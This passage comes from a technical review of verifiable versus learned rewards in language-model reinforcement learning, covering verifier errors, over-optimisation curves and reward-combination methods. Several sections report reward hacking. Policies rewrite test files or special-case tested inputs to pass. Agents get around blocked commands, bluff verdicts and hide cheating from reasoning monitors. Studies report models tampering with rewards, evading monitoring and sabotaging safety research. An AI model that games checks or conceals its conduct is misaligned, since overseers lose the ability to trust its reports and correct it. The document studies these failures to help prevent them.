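*Checking the Checkers* shows that this difference, $J$, scales the training signal, because the group baseline removes the part of the reward that right and wrong answers share. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the signal has 70% of its normal strength but still favours correct answers on average. The signal disappears at $J=0$, and when $J$ is negative, the policy learns to prefer wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same boundary and reproduces it on programming tasks with artificial errors.

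If half of Qwen's 500 MATH answers were correct, the rule-based checker rejected 21% of the correct ones and its $J$ was 0.79. The judge would have accepted 68% of the correct answers and 67% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts would have been almost useless as a reward. For any other split between correct and wrong answers, the judge's $J$ is at most 0.035 (calculated here from the error counts).

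*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to a unit-test reward and recorded the best test score during each run:

| Both error rates | $J$ | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

Error rates of up to 15% made no visible difference, and even at 40% most of the advantage over a coin flip remained. All the values come from one random seed, so small differences mean little. Only the best score was recorded, so any later decline would not show.

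Real checkers' errors are more harmful than random ones because they follow patterns. A checker that always rejects decimals trains the policy to write fractions, which does little harm. Tests that accept only one way of writing a program discourage all the others, including good ones. If the policy never guesses the required details, all its programs fail and it learns nothing from the problem.

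A checker that never accepts wrong answers has an advantage over a reward model because it never scores a correct answer below a wrong one, though it may score them the same. The reward model for Reddit summaries gave the higher score to the summary labellers liked less in about 30% of pairs. Some of these disagreements reflect differences in taste, which hardly arise when checking whether a sum is right.

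### Cost and coverage

Replacing a reward model with a checker saves relatively little computing time. Tülu 3's 8B reward model took 9 hours to train on 8 GPUs, while the final reinforcement learning run took 65 hours on the same number. The larger saving comes from not having to collect preference data or retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Preference data can be labelled without humans, though. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had another of its language models judge each pair four times.

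Good tests can also take a lot of work. Collections of mathematics problems often come with answer keys, but OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems required at least 828 individual reviews. Lean, a system for writing formal proofs, offers a stricter check, but the policy must write its argument in Lean's language.

The main limitation is how much a checker can test. Of Lambert's two examples, a program can check the sum of the primes below 20, but no simple test can establish whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. A checker also tests only part of a mathematical solution, so a response gets full reward if two mistakes cancel out and the final answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* counts this as an error only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

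By October 2026, researchers were increasingly using rewards that drop the answer key or the checker. One treats the policy's most common answer as correct, and another is the probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer. In a third, a language model scores the response against a list of criteria. These rewards can cover more tasks, but they are less reliable than a check against a trusted key. For example, if seven of ten answers contain the same mistake, a majority vote rewards the mistake.

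## How does each kind of reward fail under strong optimisation?

A reward with errors can still improve a policy for a while. As training continues, though, the policy produces more and more outputs whose scores are too high, and the score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they call a policy's use of such errors reward hacking.

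### Why a score can rise while quality falls

Random noise in a reward doesn't necessarily make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed around zero, outputs with score $s$ have an average quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

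If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall if the noise has a different distribution, for example one in which very large errors are common enough to dominate the highest scores. It can also fall if the reward's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues expect that this was the main cause in their experiments.

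Training on a rule can make errors worse because the rule omits something. ROUGE doesn't measure whether words form a sentence, so training on it produced unreadable summaries. The omission does little harm while the policy can add matching words and still write properly, but it starts to matter when matching words replace ones the sentence needs.

A learned reward can also fail because the policy's outputs no longer resemble the ones people compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose an answer of $\ell$ words has a quality of $\ell(400-\ell)/4000$, which is 4.4 at 50 words, 9.4 at 150, 10 at 200 and 0 at 400. If labellers saw only answers of 50 to 150 words, a reward model might fit a straight line through that range. It would give a worthless 400-word answer a score of 21.9. It would still order every pair within the original range correctly, so its accuracy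 on held-out comparisons would be 100%.

Training this reward model on comparisons of longer answers would correct it, but correcting ROUGE would mean rewriting the metric. The two causes of failure can overlap, because a reward model also omits whatever its labellers overlooked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that one nontrivial reward can safely replace another only if both rank all policies in the same order. Few practical rewards can meet that condition, so it matters how far a policy can be optimised against a reward before the reward fails.

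### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Tracking the decline with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the gold score along the way.

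They measured how far a policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation reduces it, and each formula has its own values for them. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Both sets of results were calculated here from the formulas.

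If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for instance, best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-N would therefore need an impractical number of samples to overoptimise badly. PPO doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

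Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could improve for longer before they declined. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less because it started from a higher level. This is mildly reassuring, because a stronger policy might have found the reward model's errors sooner. But the researchers tried only these two sizes, and warn that more capable models might manipulate a reward deliberately, which could break the pattern.

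Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy faces two limits. A KL budget of $K$ lets it select about as strictly as taking the best of $e^K$ responses, which gives a gain of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so the policy can't do better than pick the best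 of those. Together, the limits give

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a given response suits the prompt. The useful KL budget thus grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If the achievable gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

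In the test of the formula, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the labellers. For the smallest learned reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for the exact curve. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

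Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers rather than training policies. Their theory explains only why gains level off. A policy that made ideal use of the comparisons would stop improving but wouldn't get worse, so any decline has to come from errors in what the reward model learned from its data.

### Length, flattery and goblins

In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The 2024 study of direct methods added a length correction to the training objective, but this didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on length, presumably because it is easier to detect than quality.

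A reward model can learn to favour flattery from the labels themselves. If some labellers choose whichever answer agrees with them, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward agreement. A larger model or more labels from the same people wouldn't fix this. The synthetic experiments can't reveal the problem because they define the gold score as the truth, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. An early example from robotics shows the same weakness in human judgement. A simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover in front of the ball, which made the person watching think it had succeeded.

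Some biases are much harder to anticipate. Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Policies learned the habit, and it spread further when OpenAI trained later models on their outputs.

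### One hotel review for every sentence

BLEURT, the translation metric fitted to human ratings, fails more severely. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) took a translation model that had already learned from reference texts and trained it further on one metric at a time, using minimum risk training with 12 candidate translations per sentence. The English–German model trained on BLEURT often ignored the English sentence and wrote a garbled German hotel review. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations.

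BLEURT gave that hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." The translation model's training data contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce one. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data, which came partly from similar collections, led it to score such sentences highly.

The table shows how much three kinds of score had changed when the metric used for training peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

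| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (fitted to ratings) | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET (fitted to ratings) | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| UniTE (fitted to ratings) | +22% | −39% | −4% |
| BARTScore (no ratings) | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| BERTScore (no ratings) | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |

BARTScore also collapsed. It scores translations using a language model's probabilities, and on German–English it rewarded repeating the word "Mallorca" many times. It counts as a fixed reward because it wasn't fitted to human ratings. COMET, a learned reward, didn't collapse. The failures in this experiment therefore came from neural networks scoring strange texts, whether or not the networks had learned from preferences.

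Yan and colleagues also trained on BLEU, but on English–German the BLEU score never rose above its starting value. The comparison therefore can't show how well BLEU would measure quality if a policy kept raising it. BLEURT's flaw also depended on the language. When the researchers trained models to translate into English, BLEURT and most of the other metrics agreed well.

### Remedies for learned rewards

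Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if the models make different errors. When quality and error have equal variance, half of the gain in one model's score is a real gain in quality. Averaging four models with independent errors raises that share to 80%. Averaging does not reduce errors that all four share, such as scoring long answers too highly.

When Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, the model stopped producing the hotel reviews. The entropy of the translations, which they used to measure variety, fell to 6.58 with BLEURT alone and returned to 11.55 with either combination. An entropy of 11.55 is what 3,003 test sentences would give if every translation were different. Mixing some ordinary imitation loss into the training also prevented the collapse. But the evidence that the translations were good comes from other automatic metrics,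 which BLEURT's failure shows can be badly wrong.

Newer evidence suggests that combining reward models helps. In the 2026 live test of product pages, the version with several reward models did better than the version with one, though the two had also used different data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

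A more accurate judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Of the two judges used, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92%. With GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B reduced this gap, but throughout training it still credited some criteria that the panel marked as unmet.

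Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d\log k$$

Four rounds would add $1.39\,\beta d$. This estimate assumes that every round follows the same curve as the first, which the researchers didn't test. The formula implies that four rounds could raise the peak score fourfold and a hundred rounds a hundredfold, so it must fail once there are enough rounds. Fresh labels also can't correct a bias such as a preference for flattery if the new labellers share it.

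The simplest remedy is to stop early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because it made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping at the right time requires a measure of quality other than the reward. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT reward would have meant stopping after 5,750 steps, when the translation model was already producing hotel reviews.

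### Passing the test without doing the task

Fixed rewards need the same precaution. Verma mentions a run with verifiable rewards in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Unit tests are especially easy to exploit, because a model can write code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected results. Tests may also leave part of the assignment unchecked. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write their own low-level code for graphics processors but called existing library functions instead. The code passed the tests because its results were correct.

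A policy gradient can't distinguish a program that exploits the verifier from an honest one when both earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up an experiment with such equal rewards, so correct answers and exploits have equal advantages. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy therefore keeps the same ratio of exploits to correct answers as the starting model.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 10% of its attempts and cheats the test in 1%. With a weak penalty, answers that fail the test almost vanish, and the optimal policy solves the problem 91% of the time and cheats 9% of the time. If the model solves a harder problem in only 0.1% of attempts and still cheats in 1%, the optimal policy cheats 91% of the time. Real training may produce even more cheating, because one trick can work on thousands of problems that each need a different honest solution. The rate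 at which a checker accepts wrong answers therefore changes with training, and measuring it beforehand can make the checker look safer than it is.

This calculation fits what evaluators see. Rogero reports Thaman's finding that models that don't exploit standard tasks may start to exploit harder versions. Asking models not to cheat has had limited effect. In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

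Format tricks work on checkers that include a language model. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports training an agent with the benchmark's own checker as the reward. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the language model in the checker to accept wrong answers. Adding a general check of the answer's style stopped this.

Such repairs don't always last. Rogero writes that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around this. Penalising suspicious patterns of activity during training reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning, where plans to cheat often appear. But if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, the model may keep cheating and stop mentioning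 it in its reasoning.

### When guessing and bluffing pay

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess costs nothing and sometimes pays, so the policy has no reason to admit ignorance. A penalty of $\lambda$ for wrong answers changes this. When "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

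A penalty of 1 requires better than even odds, and a penalty of 3 requires more than 75%.

Too large a penalty causes the opposite problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly. At that accuracy, the break-even penalty is about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs answering at most 3% of the problems and claiming ignorance on the rest. With a penalty of about 3, tested in a single run, it kept answering. The penalties given here are converted from the paper's payoff ratios.

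Some checkers can confirm only one of two verdicts. If a model says a program is "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. But no set of tests can prove that a program is correct. A reward that gives credit for answering "correct" without proof therefore also rewards the model for calling buggy programs correct.

Let the unproved verdict earn $b$ and a confirmed bug earn $r$, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's failing input works. One model had $p=0.735$. If $b=r=1$, a bluff (giving the unproved verdict) always earns 1, while an honest attempt at a failing input earns 0.735 on average. In a GRPO group with four of each, and without division by the standard deviation, bluffs have an expected advantage of $+0.13$ and honest attempts $-0.13$. The two earn the same on average when $pr=b$, so with $b=1$ this model would need a reward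 of about 1.36 for a confirmed bug.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two programming models, the mathematics problems and several versions of a logic task, in which the model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed into bluffing. Below 1, the outcome could depend on whether the model improved in time. In one set of logic runs at a ratio of 0.95, four runs with a real checker recovered, and after 160 steps the model gave the honest verdict in 68–85% of cases where bluffing was possible. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but all four collapsed. Only the real checker rewarded the model for getting better at proving its verdicts, and in those runs the model's success rate rose from 77% to about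 87%.

Runs just above a ratio of 1 often became less honest before they recovered. The training data also contain working programs, and learning to call those "correct" makes the model say the same of buggy programs. Rewarding honesty too heavily also causes errors. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models called only 45% and 52% of working programs "correct".

Starting with a generous reward and then cutting it worked better on the harder version of the logic task. The researchers first rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs, which raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%, and then switched to a reward that had made the original model mostly bluff. In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest, while the original fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The models were small, each setting had few runs, and the researchers deliberately left one verdict unchecked. Standard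 GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.

### Misbehaviour outside the original task

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to exploit rewards in training affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero, such models became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with a reward learned from human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, and so hid part of a problem that began elsewhere in training.

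Inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developers tell the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so a model that exploits it is following instructions instead of learning to ignore them. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works. The method also has gaps, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one of several defences.

Anthropic researchers later trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable (*training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated tests, the model tampered with its reward, tried to evade monitoring and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It behaved well in evaluations without a clear grader, so a developer who ran only those would have missed the problem.

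### Which kind fails later, or less visibly?

A fair comparison would train the same starting model on the same prompts with each kind of reward, and ask people to judge the outputs at equal KL divergences. None of these studies did all of that. Yan and colleagues kept the model, data and algorithm the same, but their runs peaked after different numbers of steps, and they reported neither KL divergence nor human ratings. In Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-N comparison, ROUGE failed sooner than the reward models. That comparison held KL divergence equal, since best-of-N's KL divergence depends only on the number of samples, but it involved no policy training and is weak evidence about other fixed rewards.

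An exact check of a mathematical answer differs greatly from ROUGE. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, more optimisation can't raise the reward by making correct answers rarer on the training problems. The optimisation may still make the solutions harder to read, as happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Weak unit tests don't give the same guarantee about correctness, and a capable policy may learn early in training to pass them with incorrect code.

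How easily people notice an exploit depends more on the form it takes than on where the reward came from. A hotel review is obviously a bad translation of a news story, but a slightly flattering answer, or a program that works only on the tested inputs, can look fine. Bluffing can be equally hard to spot from a verdict alone, but Bottman and Oblomkov found that a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still separate true cases from false ones after the model had begun to bluff.

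Fixed rewards have a practical advantage because an engineer can read the rule, rerun the check and add a test for a known exploit. Unknown exploits are harder to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) says the ability to measure reward hacking across models and tasks is still limited, and proposes planting known loopholes in test environments so that a program can record when a model uses them. This makes models easier to compare, but it can't reveal loopholes that nobody planted.

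The problem persists in more capable models. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model tested with the same setup. METR therefore didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. In a survey, Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often in general. Testing a finished model also can't show whether it learned to cheat from a checker, a reward model or some other part of its training.

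## How are fixed and learned rewards combined?

Developers can use the two kinds of reward in separate stages of training, or choose the reward according to the prompt. If both apply to the same answer, they can add the scores or give the learned score only when the answer passes a fixed check. They can also write the criteria in advance and have a learned judge decide whether a text meets them. Adding the scores is the simplest method to program, but in several experiments from 2026 the easier or more variable reward dominated the other.

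### The two rounds of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on rules alone, reasoned well but was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained its successor in four steps, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes:

1. The base model imitated a few thousand solutions written in a conversational style.
2. GRPO trained it on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, including the reward for keeping to one language.
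3. DeepSeek sampled solutions from the resulting model and kept the correct ones. Training by imitation then used about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. GRPO ran for another 1,700 steps, this time with both kinds of reward.

In the last step, the type of prompt determined the reward. Rules scored the answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and each set had its own reward model. Because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, a helpfulness score was never compared directly with a correctness check. But for general prompts, DeepSeek also added a format reward and the language reward to the reward model's score.

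DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it, to interfere less with how the policy reasoned. DeepSeek trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers of similar length, so that it wouldn't learn to favour longer answers. The safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content can also appear there. Its training data consisted of 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

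DeepSeek introduced the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, adds that preference rewards were feasible at this point only because the earlier steps had made the model's reasoning solid. That is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't report a run with the order reversed.

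| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| After step 1 (imitation) | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After step 2 (rules) | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After step 3 (imitation) | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After step 4 (rules and reward models) | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard test general chat, with a language model as the judge. Step 4 raised both scores by 17 to 25 points and hardly changed the mathematics score. The rule-based training in step 2 had raised one chat score by 6 points and lowered the other by 4, so most of the later gain probably came from the 400 training steps with preference rewards. Human judges might find a smaller gain, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's own prompt format to create the helpfulness model's training pairs, and a language model judged those pairs too.

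Lambert writes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe. DeepSeek treated the preference stage as a compromise. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable reward, it relied on supervised data made with human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

### When both rewards score the same answer

Suppose that GRPO samples four answers to a mathematics problem. A check gives 1 for a right result, and a reward model scores the explanation. The last three columns show the advantages under three ways of combining the scores:

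| Answer | Check | Reward model | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, badly explained | 1 | −1 | −1.34 | −0.41 | +0.06 |
| Right, well explained | 1 | 1 | +0.45 | +1.00 | +1.61 |
| Wrong, very well explained | 0 | 3 | +1.34 | +0.41 | −0.84 |
| Wrong, well explained | 0 | 1 | −0.45 | −1.00 | −0.84 |

With plain addition, the totals are 0, 2, 3 and 1. The policy learns most strongly to write the eloquent wrong answer and to avoid the clumsy right one. Both rewards have a weight of 1, but the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, while the check's scores have one of only 0.5. GRPO's division can't correct this, because it divides both parts of the total by the same number. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a component with high variance can dominate the advantage even when the developer meant several components to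 count.

A smaller weight on the reward model would help here. Multiplying its scores by 0.35 would make the two spreads equal, but only for this prompt. When a problem is so easy that every answer is correct, the check gives all the answers the same score, so any difference in their rewards comes from the reward model, whatever its weight.

The combined spread also depends on whether the rewards agree. For a check $c$ and a learned score $s$,

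$$\operatorname{Var}(c+s)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(s)+2\operatorname{Cov}(c,s)$$

In the example this is $0.25+2-1=1.25$. If the two rewards are negatively correlated and have similar spreads, they can nearly cancel, and GRPO's division then magnifies small differences that may be only noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a second way a shared denominator makes training unstable.

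### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed to normalise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward of answer $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A last step, left out of the table above, rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. In the example, the right and well-explained answer now comes first. The eloquent wrong answer still beats the clumsy right one, though, because this method gives the rewards equal influence and doesn't put correctness first.

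They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models that had to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct, and another gave 1 for the right format. The table shows averages over five runs for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Correct calls | Right format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO on the sum, without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
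| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% probably results from a difference in scale. When the answers in a group differ only in format, their totals differ by at most 1, while totals in a group with both good and bad calls can differ by up to 6. Dividing by the standard deviation puts these differences on the same scale. Without it, the groups that differ only in format have little effect on the update. With a three-billion-parameter model, separate normalisation had a smaller lead, with 40.9% correct calls against 39.2%.

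*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalising them gives two answers with the same total the same advantage, and treats this as a loss of information about trade-offs. But if the weights express what the developer wants, such answers should count the same. Normalising each reward separately in effect changes the weights from prompt to prompt. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the remaining one gets a format advantage of $-3.87$, while a check that half the answers pass gives only $\pm1$. A correct answer with a misplaced marker would then count as one of the worst in the group. Verma's account of failed runs has a chapter on separate normalisation titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed", so the gains evidently don't appear everywhere.

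All the rewards in the GDPO experiments were rules, and no people judged the outputs. There is less evidence on adding a fixed reward to a learned one. Adding a reward model's score to the correctness check didn't help Tülu 3 on school mathematics. In translation, adding the fixed BERTScore to the learned BLEURT stopped the hotel reviews, but no people judged the translations. Chang and colleagues standardised BLEU and a reward model's score and averaged them. The average matched people's choices between chatbot answers more often than either score alone, but Chang and colleagues didn't train a policy on it.

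### Gates

Lowering the weight of a reward has little effect if the reward is easy to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, giving 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. A smaller model trained similarly learned to be brief within about 100 steps and lost accuracy as it did so. When they cut the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 for the larger model, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

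They then made the length reward conditional, so that only a correct answer could earn it:

| Length reward | Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO on the sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | Separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO on the sum | 53.3% | 29.2% |
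| For short, correct answers | Separate normalisation | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, the model kept its accuracy while its answers became much shorter. The weights also began to work as intended, and overlong answers became steadily more common as the weight fell. I wouldn't read much into the exact accuracies, because AIME has 30 problems and the 4.4-point difference between the last two rows is little more than one problem. Across the five test sets, adding the gate to separate normalisation raised accuracy on three, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on the other.

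The same kind of gate can apply to a learned score. The gated column in the four-answer example multiplies the check by $\sigma(s)$, the reward model's score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Both right answers now rank above both wrong ones, and the explanation affects the ranking only among the right ones. The score must be squeezed because Bradley-Terry scores can be negative. Multiplying the check by the raw score would give the clumsy right answer −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong one.

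On hard problems, every answer in a group may fail the correctness check, and the gate then gives them all the same reward. Adding the fixed and learned rewards would instead preserve the differences in the reward model's scores. Verma nevertheless recommends a correctness gate once a policy has begun to exploit a reward with several parts.

### A check multiplied by a discriminator

Damani and colleagues train a discriminator on example texts and multiply its score by the result of a fixed correctness check, so only correct outputs can receive a nonzero reward.

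In the first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model repaired faulty Python programs. The training set had 22,000 programs, each with unit tests and a human fix. Rewarding the model only for passing the tests raised accuracy, but it rewrote whole programs despite a prompt telling it not to. Human programmers usually change only a few tokens. With the discriminator added, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not make more of them correct.

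The second experiment had a deliberately weak check. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return its solution with the test file. It was supposed to leave that file unchanged but could pass by editing it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the example solutions, 10% of which cheated. When the check was the only reward, the policy cheated in more than 96% of its answers, with or without a KL penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated in about 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

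The KL penalty probably failed because it adds up differences token by token. A doctored test file can reuse almost every token of the original, so the policy stays close to the starting model. A discriminator that processes the whole output detects the doctored line. Cheating still increased briefly at around step 30, then fell once the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

Multiplying the two scores mattered in this task, while in program repair adding them worked about as well. Suppose the discriminator gives honest answers 0.5 and cheating answers 0.02 (both invented for illustration), and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. With addition, cheating earns 1.02 and an honest attempt earns $0.2+0.5=0.7$ on average, so cheating gets the higher reward. With multiplication, cheating earns only 0.02 and an honest attempt earns $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. When the scores are multiplied, a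 low value of either one keeps the reward low. Here the learned score made up for a bad check, but only because most of the examples were honest.

The third task was story writing, where a language-model judge replaced the check, so both parts of the reward were learned. The share of stories that a different judge, GPT-5.5, preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did marginally better on this measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues solved this by showing the discriminator summaries of each story's plot, style and tone instead.

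None of the three experiments included human judgments of the outputs. This hardly matters for the programs and number puzzles, where edit size and true accuracy are easy to measure, but it is a real gap for the stories.

### Written criteria and a learned judge

Many requests have several requirements, and no program can check all of them. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" becomes three questions, and an answer that gets a yes on two of them earns a reward of 2/3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists before training, and they never changed. A second language model judged the answers, so the reward combines fixed criteria with learned judgments.

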